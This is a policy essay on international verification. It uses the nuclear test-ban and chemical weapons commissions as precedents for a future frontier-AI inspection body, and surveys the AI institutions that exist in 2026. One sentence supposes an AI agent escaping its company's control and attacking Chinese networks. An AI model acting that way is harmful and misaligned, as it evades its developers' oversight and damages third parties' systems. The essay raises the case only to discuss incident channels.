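The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty forbids all nuclear explosions. It opened for signature in September 1996 and is still not in force. A preparatory commission in Vienna has nevertheless built most of the treaty's global monitoring network and operates it every day. The commission also trains inspectors, but they have only searched for simulated explosions.

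### The scientists who started first

In 1957 the United States set off a small nuclear device under Nevada, the first test whose radioactive products all stayed underground. Anyone monitoring a ban would have to rely on seismic waves to detect such tests. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) recounts that the US Atomic Energy Commission first put the maximum detection distance at 400 km. After scientists protested, the Commission raised the figure to 3,700 km, based on a signal in Alaska that was no stronger than many others recorded there that day.

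Experts from both blocs met in Geneva in 1958. The British delegation proposed up to 170 monitoring posts, which could have identified 90% of earthquakes as strong as a five-kiloton explosion. The rest would have required on-site inspections. The Soviet Union expected about 20 such cases a year and the United States about 100. Governments never built the posts, but the dispute shows that seismology mattered politically because any tremor the instruments could not explain could have led to a demand to enter Soviet territory.

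Experts went on meeting occasionally until 1973. Two Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, then concluded that a permanent group with a political mandate would achieve more. The Geneva disarmament conference set up the Group of Scientific Experts in July 1976 to specify a network of seismic stations, the communication links between them and the centres that would analyse their data. The Soviet Union missed the first session but had joined by the following summer, and China had joined by 1986.

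The group ran three global trials, mostly on natural earthquakes:

- In 1984, stations sent short reports of when a tremor arrived and how strong it was, mainly over the network that weather services used. The existing links could carry these summaries, but experts need the full recording to study a suspicious event.
- In 1991, stations also sent full recordings over faster links. Centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia, analysed them in parallel.
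- From 1995 to 2000, the group tested a prototype of a single central data centre. Full operation began on 1 January 1995, while diplomats were still negotiating the treaty.

The Ad Hoc Group of Scientific Experts included a preliminary operations manual for the data centres in its third report, in 1984, twelve years before there was a treaty. The negotiating mandate, reproduced by the Acronym Institute, required the diplomats to take the group's work into account, and the final treaty clearly resembles it. The plan for the third trial had 58 primary and 93 auxiliary seismic stations, and the treaty has 50 and 120. Ringdal (1996) credits the group with making seismic monitoring the most developed of the treaty's four technologies. He had been the group's scientific secretary, so he was not a neutral judge, but the station numbers support his claim.

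The group did not get governments to negotiate, though. It worked for more than 17 years before full negotiations began in 1994, after the Cold War had ended. Six of the nine governments now keeping the treaty from entering into force (China, Egypt, India, Pakistan, Russia and the United States) had sent experts to the group, Russia as part of the Soviet Union. These experts could agree on how to detect a test even though their governments had not agreed to give up testing.

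### The joint experiment of 1988

The United States and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty in 1974 that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but neither had ratified it. The Reagan administration doubted that it could measure Soviet explosions accurately enough from a distance. In 1988 each government agreed to let the other measure one of its tests on site. Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada on 17 August, and American scientists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan on 14 September.

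The American method measured the size of an explosion with a cable in a hole close to the bomb. The spreading shock wave crushed the cable, and the speed at which the cable shortened indicated the explosion's size. Seismic stations recorded the same tests from far away. The experiment showed that each side could operate its own instruments at the other's most secret sites, and that on-site and seismic estimates broadly agreed.

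In June 1990 the two governments signed new verification rules for the 1974 treaty, which entered into force that December. The experiment was not the only cause, because relations had improved greatly by then, but it did address Washington's stated objection to ratifying. It is also a clear case of on-site measurement before a treaty was in force, and it required only two invitations. The experiment could not show whether visiting scientists would find a hidden test, because the hosts had told them exactly where and when to look.

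### Why the test ban is not in force

The treaty takes effect 180 days after 44 named states have all ratified it. According to the treaty's preparatory commission, usually known as the CTBTO (2025), the negotiators chose the members of the Geneva conference that appeared on IAEA lists of states with nuclear power or research reactors. This rule was meant to bind every country that might plausibly build a bomb, but it also let any one of the 44 block the treaty.

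Nine ratifications are missing:

| Position | States |
|---|---|
| Signed but not ratified | China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia, United States |
| Not signed | India, North Korea, Pakistan |

The US Senate voted 51–48 against ratification in 1999. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in November 2023, citing the US failure to ratify.

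Nearly all other states support the treaty. When Tonga ratified in July 2026, the CTBTO (2026) counted 188 signatures and 179 ratifications. But none of the 44 has ratified since Indonesia did in February 2012. Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), says that progress with the nine has stopped. The monitoring network kept growing throughout those years, so a working verification system has evidently not been enough to persuade the nine to ratify.

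### A network built by consent

The signatories created the preparatory commission in November 1996 and its staff started work the following March. Every signatory belongs to it, including China, Russia and the United States. The CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives the state of the network at the end of 2025:

| Type of facility | What it picks up | Planned | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | Waves through the ground | 50 | 45 |
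| Auxiliary seismic | The same, for extra detail | 120 | 110 |
| Hydroacoustic | Sound in the oceans | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound | Very low sound in the air | 60 | 54 |
| Radionuclide | Radioactive particles, and gases at some stations | 80 | 73 |
| Laboratories | Radioactivity in samples | 16 | 14 |
| Total | | 337 | 307 |

The facilities are in 89 countries, and the stations send their readings to a data centre in Vienna. Analysts there locate events and pass the results to all signatories. The treaty leaves governments, not the analysts, to judge whether an event was a bomb test.

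A country can host a station without ratifying the treaty. China, which has not ratified it, had one of its infrasound stations certified in 2025. By the end of that year, 50 of the 89 host countries had signed an agreement or arrangement with the commission, and 42 of these were in force. They cover matters such as immunities and customs duties, and help keep replacement parts from getting stuck at borders.

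The commission had 325 staff at the end of 2025. Its 2026 budget is $80.6 million plus €58.7 million, with no increase from 2025. Signatories have to pay whether or not they have ratified, but about 16% of the 2025 contributions were still outstanding at the end of that year, compared with about 5% a year earlier. Nobody expected this preparatory body to last thirty years, and some of its thirty-year-old equipment is wearing out. In 2025 it made urgent purchases for 18 stations that had stopped working properly or were at risk of it. The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) reports that funding problems threaten the monitoring effort.

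### North Korea's six tests

The network detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests, from 2006 to 2017, although North Korea has not signed the treaty or given anyone permission to monitor it.

Analysts can estimate how far away an event was because seismic waves travel at different speeds. The fastest move through the rock beneath the crust at about 8 km per second, and a slower type at about 4.5 km per second. For a station within a few hundred kilometres,

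distance ≈ delay between the two × (8 × 4.5) ÷ (8 − 4.5)

A delay of 60 seconds means the source is about 620 km away, and readings from several stations show where it is. The shape of the waves helps distinguish explosions from earthquakes, because an explosion pushes outwards in every direction while an earthquake makes blocks of rock slide past each other.

Seismic waves cannot prove that an explosion was nuclear, so analysts also look for radioactive gases such as xenon, which may seep out of the rock and drift with the wind. A station in northern Canada picked up xenon about two weeks after the 2006 test. No station found any after the 2009 test. After the 2013 test, traces took almost two months to reach a station in Japan.

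### The event of June 2020

The network is much less useful for very small explosions. In a statement of 6 February, the CTBTO (2026) said it can detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb.

That same day, the United States accused China of having conducted a secret test on 22 June 2020. China denied it. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* reports that an American official later put the alleged test's seismic magnitude at about 2.75. Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded two very small tremors 12 seconds apart. Robert Floyd, who heads the commission, said in a second statement that both were far below the 500-tonne level and that their cause could not be established "with this data alone" (CTBTO (2026)).

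Floyd added that the treaty has mechanisms for settling such disputes, but that nobody can use them until it enters into force. The most important is the on-site inspection, which a member state would request and at least 30 of the 51 members of an Executive Council would have to approve. That council does not exist yet, and neither does the conference of member states that could suspend a violator's rights, recommend joint measures against it or refer the case to the United Nations.

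Even with the treaty in force, an inspection of this event would have been difficult. The treaty limits an inspection to an area of 1,000 square kilometres, no more than 50 km across, so one inspection could not have covered both of the locations that Floyd gave, which are about 59 km apart. The United States also made its accusation more than five years after the event, when some of the evidence would have gone. Inspectors look for argon-37, a radioactive gas that an underground explosion creates in the surrounding rock, and half of it decays every 35 days.

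Governments could allow visits voluntarily. Kimball's group and other experts suggested in 2005 that the nuclear powers take confidence-building measures at their test sites, but some governments called this premature. In 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the American nuclear weapons agency, proposed that the United States, Russia and China use radiation detectors to observe each other's permitted experiments. Kimball was still calling for voluntary measures in September 2026. Such visits would be physically simpler than the 1988 experiment, but governments have not issued the invitations.

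It is harder to say whether the network has prevented tests. Since 1996 only India, Pakistan and North Korea have tested openly, and none of them has signed the treaty. But the United States had already stopped testing in 1992, before the network existed, and President Trump has threatened to resume. The network makes a sizeable test very hard to hide, which probably strengthens the habit of not testing, but it cannot stop a government from testing.

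### Inspectors without a site

The commission has prepared for inspections as far as it can. At the end of 2025 it had 140 stand-in inspectors on its roster and 96 more in training, from 74 countries in total. The inspectors have a draft operational manual, which the signatories are still working on almost thirty years after starting it.

The largest rehearsal in twelve years took place in Namibia from 10 October to 20 November 2026. About 250 experts took part, with 150 tonnes of equipment, according to Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026). They searched about 900 square kilometres of the Erongo region, close to the largest area the treaty allows, for sites the organisers had planted. Hartman (2026), in *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo*, puts the cost at 150 million Namibian dollars, very roughly US$9 million.

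Some participants played the inspectors, others officials of the inspected state, and a third group the countries that had demanded the inspection. Russian experts took part. In Kommersant's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026), Floyd explains that planning on paper cannot anticipate everything. This is a good reason to hold such exercises, and the commission has learned from earlier ones in Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014.

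But the exercises also depend on a willing host. Sri Lanka was due to host this one but told the commission in February 2025 that it could not, so the exercise moved to Namibia and was postponed to 2026. A real inspection would be no use if the suspected country could withdraw in the same way.

Sensors could operate before the treaty took effect because the countries hosting them consented, and the suspected country did not have to be one of them. Only the suspected country can grant inspectors the right to enter a suspected site, so that right had to wait for the treaty. States could in principle apply the inspection rules provisionally, but a country that refuses to ratify the treaty has little reason to accept them that way.

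### The chemical weapons commission

The preparatory commission for chemical weapons had a much shorter wait. Governments opened the Chemical Weapons Convention for signature in January 1993, and the commission began work in The Hague the following month. It trained inspectors, chose their equipment, and drafted inspection procedures and rules for protecting companies' secrets. The convention entered into force on 29 April 1997, and its new organisation was able to begin inspections that June.

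The two commissions did similar work, but their treaties had very different conditions for entry into force:

| | Chemical weapons | Nuclear test ban |
|---|---|---|
| Opened for signature | January 1993 | September 1996 |
| Ratifications needed | Any 65 states | 44 named states |
| Result | In force after about four years | Not in force after thirty |
| Inspections | Real ones from June 1997 | Simulated ones only |

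The fixed number of ratifications created a deadline. Hungary became the 65th state to ratify in October 1996, which meant the treaty would take effect 180 days later. The United States ratified four days before that date. American senators had a reason to decide by then, because if the country stayed out it could not sit on the organisation's governing council or supply inspectors.

Based on the dates in the CTBTO's annual report, the test ban treaty passed 65 ratifications in autumn 2000. Under the chemical weapons rule, it would have entered into force in spring 2001, and the commission could then have become a full organisation with the right to inspect in the countries that had joined. It still could not have inspected the site in China, because China would not have been bound by the treaty.

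A treaty on frontier AI would face the same choice. If it had to wait for the United States and China to join, either could delay it for decades, but if it started without them, its inspectors would have no right to enter the countries that matter most. The chemical weapons case offers some hope that a starting date can bring in a hesitant power. However, the United States had already decided to destroy its own chemical weapons, and it has made no similar decision about frontier AI.

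### What an AI body could do now

An early AI body could begin by testing verification tools, as some companies already do. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo describes its pilot, which copies network traffic from a rack of Nvidia H200 chips and recomputes some of the work to check what the chips did. Lucid Computing runs a testbed where a government-funded team attacks the monitoring tools. That team controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes, which is valuable because both companies have an interest in finding that verification works.

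The Group of Scientific Experts went further by having many countries use agreed formats and compare results. An AI group could do the same, but it would need someone to volunteer a data centre and some training runs. The seismologists could use earthquakes, which happen every day and involve no trade secrets.

The next step would be trial inspections at those volunteered sites. The operator would declare its chips and jobs. A separate team would then hide an undeclared training run among the permitted work, or in some trials hide nothing, without telling the inspectors which. After a set number of days, the organisers would count missed violations and false alarms, and ask the operator which secrets the inspectors had learned. They could repeat the trials with runs of 10²⁶ and 10²⁴ FLOP to find the lowest limit inspectors could check. People who had taken part in several trials would be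 the obvious first recruits for a permanent inspectorate.

The United States and China could also copy the 1988 experiment. Each would bring its own instruments to one of the other's data centres and measure a harmless training run whose size both sides knew. This would show whether their instruments agreed before any limit depended on them. The experiment would not need ratification, but both governments would have to be willing to let a rival's engineers into a data centre.

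Starting with sensors would be harder for an AI body than it was for the test-ban commission. Seismic waves cross borders, so a station in Kazakhstan could record tremors in China. Most of the evidence about a training run stays inside the building. Satellites can spot a large data centre, but the body would need the inspected country's consent from the first day to use sensors that show what the chips are doing.

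The body would also have to prepare without knowing the rule it would have to check. The seismologists had no treaty text either, but they knew they were looking for explosions. An AI body would not know how low a training limit its sensors had to check. The field also moves so fast that the body could hardly wait twelve years between major exercises.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues want to combine the two precedents, with an organisation modelled on the chemical weapons inspectorate and a monitoring network inspired by the test ban's. The part of the network that would use data supplied voluntarily by operators could begin now. Their proposed challenge inspections, which unusual computing activity would trigger automatically, would have to wait for a treaty. Until a treaty binds its government, an operator could stop sending data or refuse entry as soon as the readings looked suspicious,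 and inspectors would have no right to insist.

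## What powers do the AI bodies that exist in 2026 have?

Governments have set up several international bodies for AI, but as of December 2026 none has a general right to inspect data centres, and most cannot require anything from anyone. The main exception is the European Union's AI Office, which can order a developer to hand over documents or provide access to a model for testing, and can fine one that refuses. The table shows how far each body's powers extend, on a scale from convening governments to imposing consequences.

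| Body | Legal basis | What it can demand | Highest power |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue | General Assembly resolution | Nothing | Convening |
| UN scientific panel | General Assembly resolution | Nothing | Assessing evidence |
| Network of national AI institutes | Informal cooperation | Nothing | Assessing evidence |
| US–China dialogue | Political understanding | Nothing | Convening |
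| White House accord | Companies' voluntary commitments | Nothing by law; six companies have promised audits | Setting standards, in one country |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Founding agreement | Annual contributions from members | Coordinating standards |
| Council of Europe convention | Substantive treaty | Reports from governments that join | Collecting reports |
| EU AI Office | EU law | Information, access to models and changes to them | Imposing consequences |

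### The UN panel and Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created both bodies in August 2025 through resolution 79/325. Such a resolution can set up and fund a committee but cannot oblige a government or company to cooperate.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair it. Its preliminary report, from July 2026, aims to weigh risks and benefits without undue optimism or pessimism. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) highlights the panel's finding that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. The panel also found that the software tasks AI agents can handle are doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling the agents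 lag behind.

The panel warned that by the time evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act. The panel's lack of any right to see unreleased models or companies' internal test results makes this problem worse. The co-chairs also declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the panel's work. That is sensible for a scientific body that needs the trust of rival governments, but somebody else then has to turn its findings into rules.

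The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is the obvious place for that, but it has only just begun. Its first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, was open to all 193 UN members, along with companies, researchers and civil society. The organisers had received over 1,500 written submissions. Most other groups ranked safety first, but governments ranked help with building up their AI capacity first, which suggests that most of them were not seeking an international inspectorate.

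A second session will take place in New York in May 2027. Tanner and colleagues summarise a July discussion in which participants pointed out that the General Assembly has so far authorised no session after that one, while the panel has a three-year mandate.

### The network of national institutes

In November 2024 nine countries and the EU formed a network of government institutes that test AI models. They first called it a network of AI safety institutes, then renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science a year later. It has no founding agreement. Members compare methods and run joint tests, in which several institutes examine the same model to see whether they get the same results. The seismologists who prepared the nuclear test ban did similar work.

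The network has access only to the models its members can obtain in their own countries. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has agreements with AI companies to evaluate their models before release. Its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI were announced in May 2026, and those with Anthropic and OpenAI are older. All of them are voluntary, and a company could withdraw without breaking the law.

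In June, President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to powerful models before release. It expressly rules out compulsory licensing. Tanner and colleagues note that the order doesn't mention testing, and that it puts the Treasury and two security agencies in the lead and gives CAISI's parent body only a consultative role. It is therefore unclear whether early access will produce any test results, or whether American officials could share them with the other institutes.

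The G7 has a related scheme, the Hiroshima process, under which developers can report how they manage risks. Ministers updated it in May 2026, but the leaders' texts from the June summit left it out.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. The administration now uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

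Deadlines for the accord were set on 3 December. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

The companies are supposed to hire auditors a month before the standards exist. An auditor who started work immediately would have to judge a company against the company's own rules. The companies will also pay the auditors. This is normal in finance, but there the law punishes auditors who sign off false accounts. The accord is only a promise, although the administration can hurt a developer in other ways, as it showed in June when it cut foreign users off from Anthropic's models.

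No other government is a party to the accord. It could still matter abroad, because an international body could much more easily check six companies that already had auditors and written controls. The US-led forum that Altman proposed would need something like the accord to build on.

### The US–China channel

The United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents in September 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). By the UN panel's figures, the two countries have about 90% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, so an arrangement between them could cover most frontier AI development.

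The agreement between the US and China is still vague. After meeting President Xi in Shenzhen in November, Trump said that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), China said the two countries should keep AI under human control. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks contained this.

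If an American company lost control of an AI agent and the agent began attacking Chinese networks, a quick message through an incident channel might stop Beijing from treating the attack as deliberate. But each government decides what to report, and neither gains a way to check what the other is training.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2024) is the only substantive treaty among these arrangements. The Council, a human rights organisation of 46 states, is separate from the EU. Governments that join the convention must make sure the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The United States, Britain and the EU signed it in September 2024.

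The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three members of the Council of Europe, have ratified it. Published accounts conflict on how many have ratified it. The international lawyer Magliveras, writing after July 2026 and citing the Council of Europe's own list, counted none. In 2025, the European Commission asked national governments to let the EU become a party (*Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision*, 2025).

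Each party has to report on what it has done, first within two years of the convention applying to it and regularly after that. A conference of the parties can discuss the reports and make recommendations, but it cannot send inspectors or punish anyone. The convention also lets governments exempt activities that protect national security, and it mostly excludes research on systems not yet available for use. A large secret training run could fall under both exceptions.

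### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in 2025, and 29 states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Eight more had joined by early August, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), a briefing from a European office that monitors Chinese standards. By November, WAICO had 38 founding members.

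WAICO's members include Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia and Pakistan. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the first 37 cover nearly half of the world's land and population. But the United States, Japan, South Korea, India and every EU country have stayed out (Hárs 2026, *WAICO emerges*). China is the only member with developers near the frontier, so WAICO's share of the largest AI supercomputers is probably not much above China's 15%.

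In legal form, WAICO is the closest thing AI has to the early IAEA. States have negotiated a founding agreement for an intergovernmental organisation before agreeing on any treaty that limits what they do. The resemblance largely ends with the list of functions. According to Magliveras, Article 3 confines the organisation to civilian AI and gives it six tasks:

- matching countries that need AI technology with those that can supply it
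- helping members build up their AI capacity
- aligning national strategies, governance rules and technical standards
- encouraging joint research and open-source development
- promoting global governance of AI in line with the UN's work
- cooperating with other international organisations

None of these involves inspecting a site or judging whether a member has broken a rule. The IAEA Statute included safeguards from the start, but WAICO has no comparable power that it could use later.

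Magliveras suggests that WAICO might nevertheless produce legally binding principles on AI without a further treaty. That seems doubtful, because a mandate to align rules and build consensus is a weak basis for binding a member that disagrees, and the organisation also promises to respect national sovereignty. Hárs calls WAICO the first international organisation created to regulate AI, but its tasks have more to do with spreading the technology than with regulating it.

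The organisation has a Council, which takes the decisions, and a Secretariat, which carries them out. Under Article 7, at least two thirds of all members must be present for the Council to decide anything. The Council first tries to reach consensus. If that fails, a proposal needs the votes of two thirds of the members present and voting.

With the 29 original signatories as members, the quorum would be 20, since two thirds of 29 is 19.3. Two thirds of 20 is 13.3, so a proposal would need 14 votes. Magliveras gives the figure as 13, but 13 votes out of 20 is only 65%.

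| Members | Quorum | Votes needed if only a quorum attends | Votes needed if all attend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 |

These figures assume that nobody abstains. Many international bodies don't count an abstaining state as voting, and under that rule fewer votes would be enough. Magliveras also warns that, with three members, a single state could take a decision. That could happen only if the other state present abstained, because one vote out of two falls short of two thirds. The broader worry is still fair, because two governments could run what is meant to be a world organisation. China has no formal veto, but as the host and by far the most advanced member, it has more influence than its vote alone gives it.

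The three-member case is realistic because the agreement needs only three ratifications to enter into force. China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November, and on 9 November a foreign ministry spokesman said that China was the first to ratify, according to Xinhua. At that point the agreement still needed ratification by any two of the other founding members. WAICO is therefore unlikely to be held up for decades like the test ban treaty, but it could start very small.

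WAICO's members will pay annual contributions on a scale based on the Universal Postal Union's. The organisation may also accept money from companies, individuals and other governments if the Council agrees and the money doesn't distort the organisation's purposes. Such funding is a modest risk for a body that trains officials and matches buyers with suppliers, but it would be a serious one for an inspectorate, which might take money from a developer it had to inspect. A member can leave on a year's notice.

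China presents the organisation as an answer to the Global South. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General Guterres called it a "natural development" of an initiative Xi launched in 2023, though Hárs observes that Guterres did not explicitly endorse the organisation.

### The EU's AI Office

The AI Office is part of the European Commission rather than a separate international organisation, but it supervises AI developers, including American and Chinese ones, that offer their models in the EU's 27 countries. The Commission set it up in January 2024, about six months before the EU's AI Act entered into force, so it is a small example of an institution that came before its rules.

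The EU's AI Act rests mainly on Article 114 of an existing treaty, the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU pass laws to make its single market work. Member states had already agreed to be bound by such laws, even when outvoted, so no parliament had to ratify a new treaty on AI. ICAO's compulsory audits similarly rested on a much older agreement.

The Office's powers over general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots, work roughly as follows:

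1. Notification. A developer must tell the Commission within two weeks of finding that a model meets, or will meet, a training threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Above it, the law presumes that the model poses a systemic risk, and the developer has to test the model, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.
2. Information. The Commission can request the model's technical documentation and anything else it needs to check compliance.
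3. Evaluation. If the documents are insufficient, or if it suspects a systemic risk, the Office can test the model itself or appoint independent experts. It can require access through a remote connection or to the source code.
4. Orders. The Commission can require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market.
5. Fines. A developer that breaks the rules, gives false information or refuses access faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

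Developers of new models have had these duties since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The EU has separately delayed the Act's rules on high-risk uses of AI, in areas such as hiring, by 16 months.

For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the largest possible fine would be €1.2 billion. That may not deter a developer that expects to earn more by releasing a model early, but losing the European market could cost it far more. Both penalties depend on the company wanting to do business in Europe.

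These powers leave large gaps if the aim is to stop dangerous training. The 30,000-chip data centre in the earlier example could reach the 10²⁵ threshold in about ten days, and the Act does not prohibit exceeding it. The rules on models give the AI Office no right to enter a data centre and count chips. They largely do not cover models that a company uses only in its own laboratory outside Europe, and the Act exempts systems for purely military or national security purposes. The Office is therefore strong evidence that a cross-border authority can supervise commercial AI, but much weaker evidence that one could enforce a halt.

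### Who could gain stronger powers, and who would object

The EU could give the AI Office a right to inspect sites by amending the AI Act. The Commission would propose the change, and the European Parliament and a qualified majority of governments would have to approve it, so no single country could block it. The power could be modelled on that of the Commission's competition officials, who can already enter companies' premises to search for evidence of cartels. The new inspectors still could not enter sites outside the EU, such as a data centre in Texas. American developers would certainly object, and the US government probably would too. European governments have just delayed part of the Act and may also be reluctant to support the change.

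It would be easier to review states than to inspect sites, and the network of institutes could begin without a treaty, as the Basel Committee did. The institutes would only have to agree on a charter and let each other's experts examine how well they test models. The institutes themselves would be the most likely to object, because most of them depend on developers' goodwill for access, and a poor rating could embarrass the government that funds them.

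The Council of Europe has more experience of such reviews than any other body in the table. Its committee on money laundering, Moneyval, already sends experts to evaluate countries, as one of the nine regional bodies that apply FATF's standards. Parties to the AI convention could adopt the same procedure in a protocol, an additional treaty that binds only the states that ratify it. Governments that insisted on the convention's exception for national security would want to keep it. The United States signed the convention under President Biden, but the current administration is unlikely to submit to reviews.

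The UN General Assembly could extend the Dialogue and ask governments to volunteer for reviews, but no resolution it passed could give inspectors a right of entry. The session in May 2027 would be a natural time to ask for volunteers, because it coincides with a review of the agreement that led to the Dialogue. The United States sent only a working-level delegation to Geneva, where its speaker emphasised adoption and economic growth. Many poorer countries would rather spend the money on training and infrastructure.

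WAICO's Council can set up subsidiary bodies, and its tasks arguably include helping members improve their regulation. It could therefore offer voluntary reviews with as few as 14 votes out of 29. Compulsory inspections would need an amendment or a separate treaty. China would have the most to lose, because it is the only member with frontier developers. The United States would be very unlikely to accept inspectors from an organisation based in Shanghai. Members that joined for technology and training might also leave if they had to accept inspections in return.

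Pax Silica, which the United States launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips and minerals, could provide a useful part of an AI inspection system. It had 24 signatories after its June 2026 summit, including the EU and the Netherlands, where ASML makes its chipmaking machines. Tanner and colleagues report that the State Department plans a platform to certify and track shipments of semiconductors and AI equipment, starting with a trial in Panama's ports. The platform is meant to speed up trade, but its records would also help an inspection agency trace chips. Members could agree to share these records without a treaty. Companies would worry about revealing their customers, and China would see the scheme as another export control.

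The United States and China, which have the most to inspect, could also act without waiting for any of these bodies. They could use their new dialogue to arrange a data-centre version of the 1988 nuclear test experiment, but a lasting right of entry would need a binding commitment from both. Their intelligence agencies would have strong reasons to resist, as would companies afraid of losing their models' weights.

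## Should the institution be built first?

No international body has a right to enter an American or Chinese data centre, and neither government has offered one. Some advocates want to prepare anyway, so that inspectors, tools and procedures are ready if the two governments change their minds. Their argument has four premises:

1. AI advances faster than governments can conclude treaties.
2. Verification tools and trained inspectors take years to produce.
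3. States will not sign limits they cannot verify.
4. A later treaty can give duties to a body that already exists.

The conclusion is that governments should start building an institution now. Few people defend all four premises, and those who accept the conclusion want quite different institutions.

### The premises and who holds them

Chesterman and Hall rely mainly on speed, the first of the four problems they list. The others are fragmented national rules, unaccountable companies and unequally shared benefits. The two authors think building guardrails before a disaster almost always costs less than making repairs afterwards.

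The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, cites an estimate that the length of the software tasks AI models can complete, measured by how long they take people, doubles about every seven months. Eisenhower's 1953 proposal took about 43 months to become a working IAEA. At the estimated rate, task length would double six times in that period, a 64-fold increase.

Scher and Thiergart accept the second premise, judging that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed need years of research before anyone could use them. Work on some of these, such as data centres that both sides trust and better protection of model weights against theft, has to start early. Harack and colleagues think states could verify rules on data-centre computing within a few years if they made a serious effort.

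If the length of tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every seven months, it will have grown about 35-fold by the time even a system that takes only three years to build is ready. That may be too late for the period that matters most, though starting now is still better than starting later. The Institute for Progress expects that governments may want a deal before the technology for checking compliance is ready, and that intelligence agencies would then have to do much of the checking.

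Baker and colleagues support the third premise. They argue that states may refuse to limit their own AI if they cannot trust others to do the same, because limiting only their own could put them at a strategic disadvantage. Harack and colleagues agree that whether an agreement is politically feasible can depend on whether states can verify it, and conclude that investing in verification now can widen the political options later.

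The premise is too strong as a general rule. Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 even though it provided for no inspectors, and the Soviet Union went on to run a large secret weapons programme. A more defensible version is that rivals are unlikely to keep to an unverified limit on something they value highly. Verification is also not enough by itself. The test ban treaty's monitoring network works, but nine governments still keep the treaty from taking effect.

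The fourth premise comes from nuclear history. The Non-Proliferation Treaty could rely on the IAEA's existing safeguards, and a later AI treaty could build on the agency Chesterman and Hall propose in the same way.

### The employees' letter

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that the companies could be close to automating AI research, and that AI capabilities might then outgrow anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

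The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, counted 1,224 signatories to the letter a day after its publication. They included the chief executive of Anthropic and the chief scientist of OpenAI, and both companies endorsed the letter. About 10% of Anthropic employees had signed, compared with 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff.

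The employees asked for the ability to slow down, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The wording, which Fortune (2026) called "notably careful and slightly vague", helped people with different views to sign. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thought it was obviously good to have the option, because a change of pace would be hard to coordinate and would need preparation. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI accepted that the tools might never be used. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, wanted a plan but thought it could start with the United States and China instead of a global mechanism.

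"Governance tools" could include an international agency, but the letter does not mention one. The letter is good evidence that people close to the technology want preparation to start, but much weaker evidence for the kind of agency that Chesterman and Hall propose.

### Paying for an option

The Institute for Progress examined the employees' claims and found evidence of rapid progress towards automated AI research. It was less sure how much this would speed up AI or how dangerous it would be. It therefore chose 23 measures that would cost little, or bring other benefits, if the danger turned out to be small.

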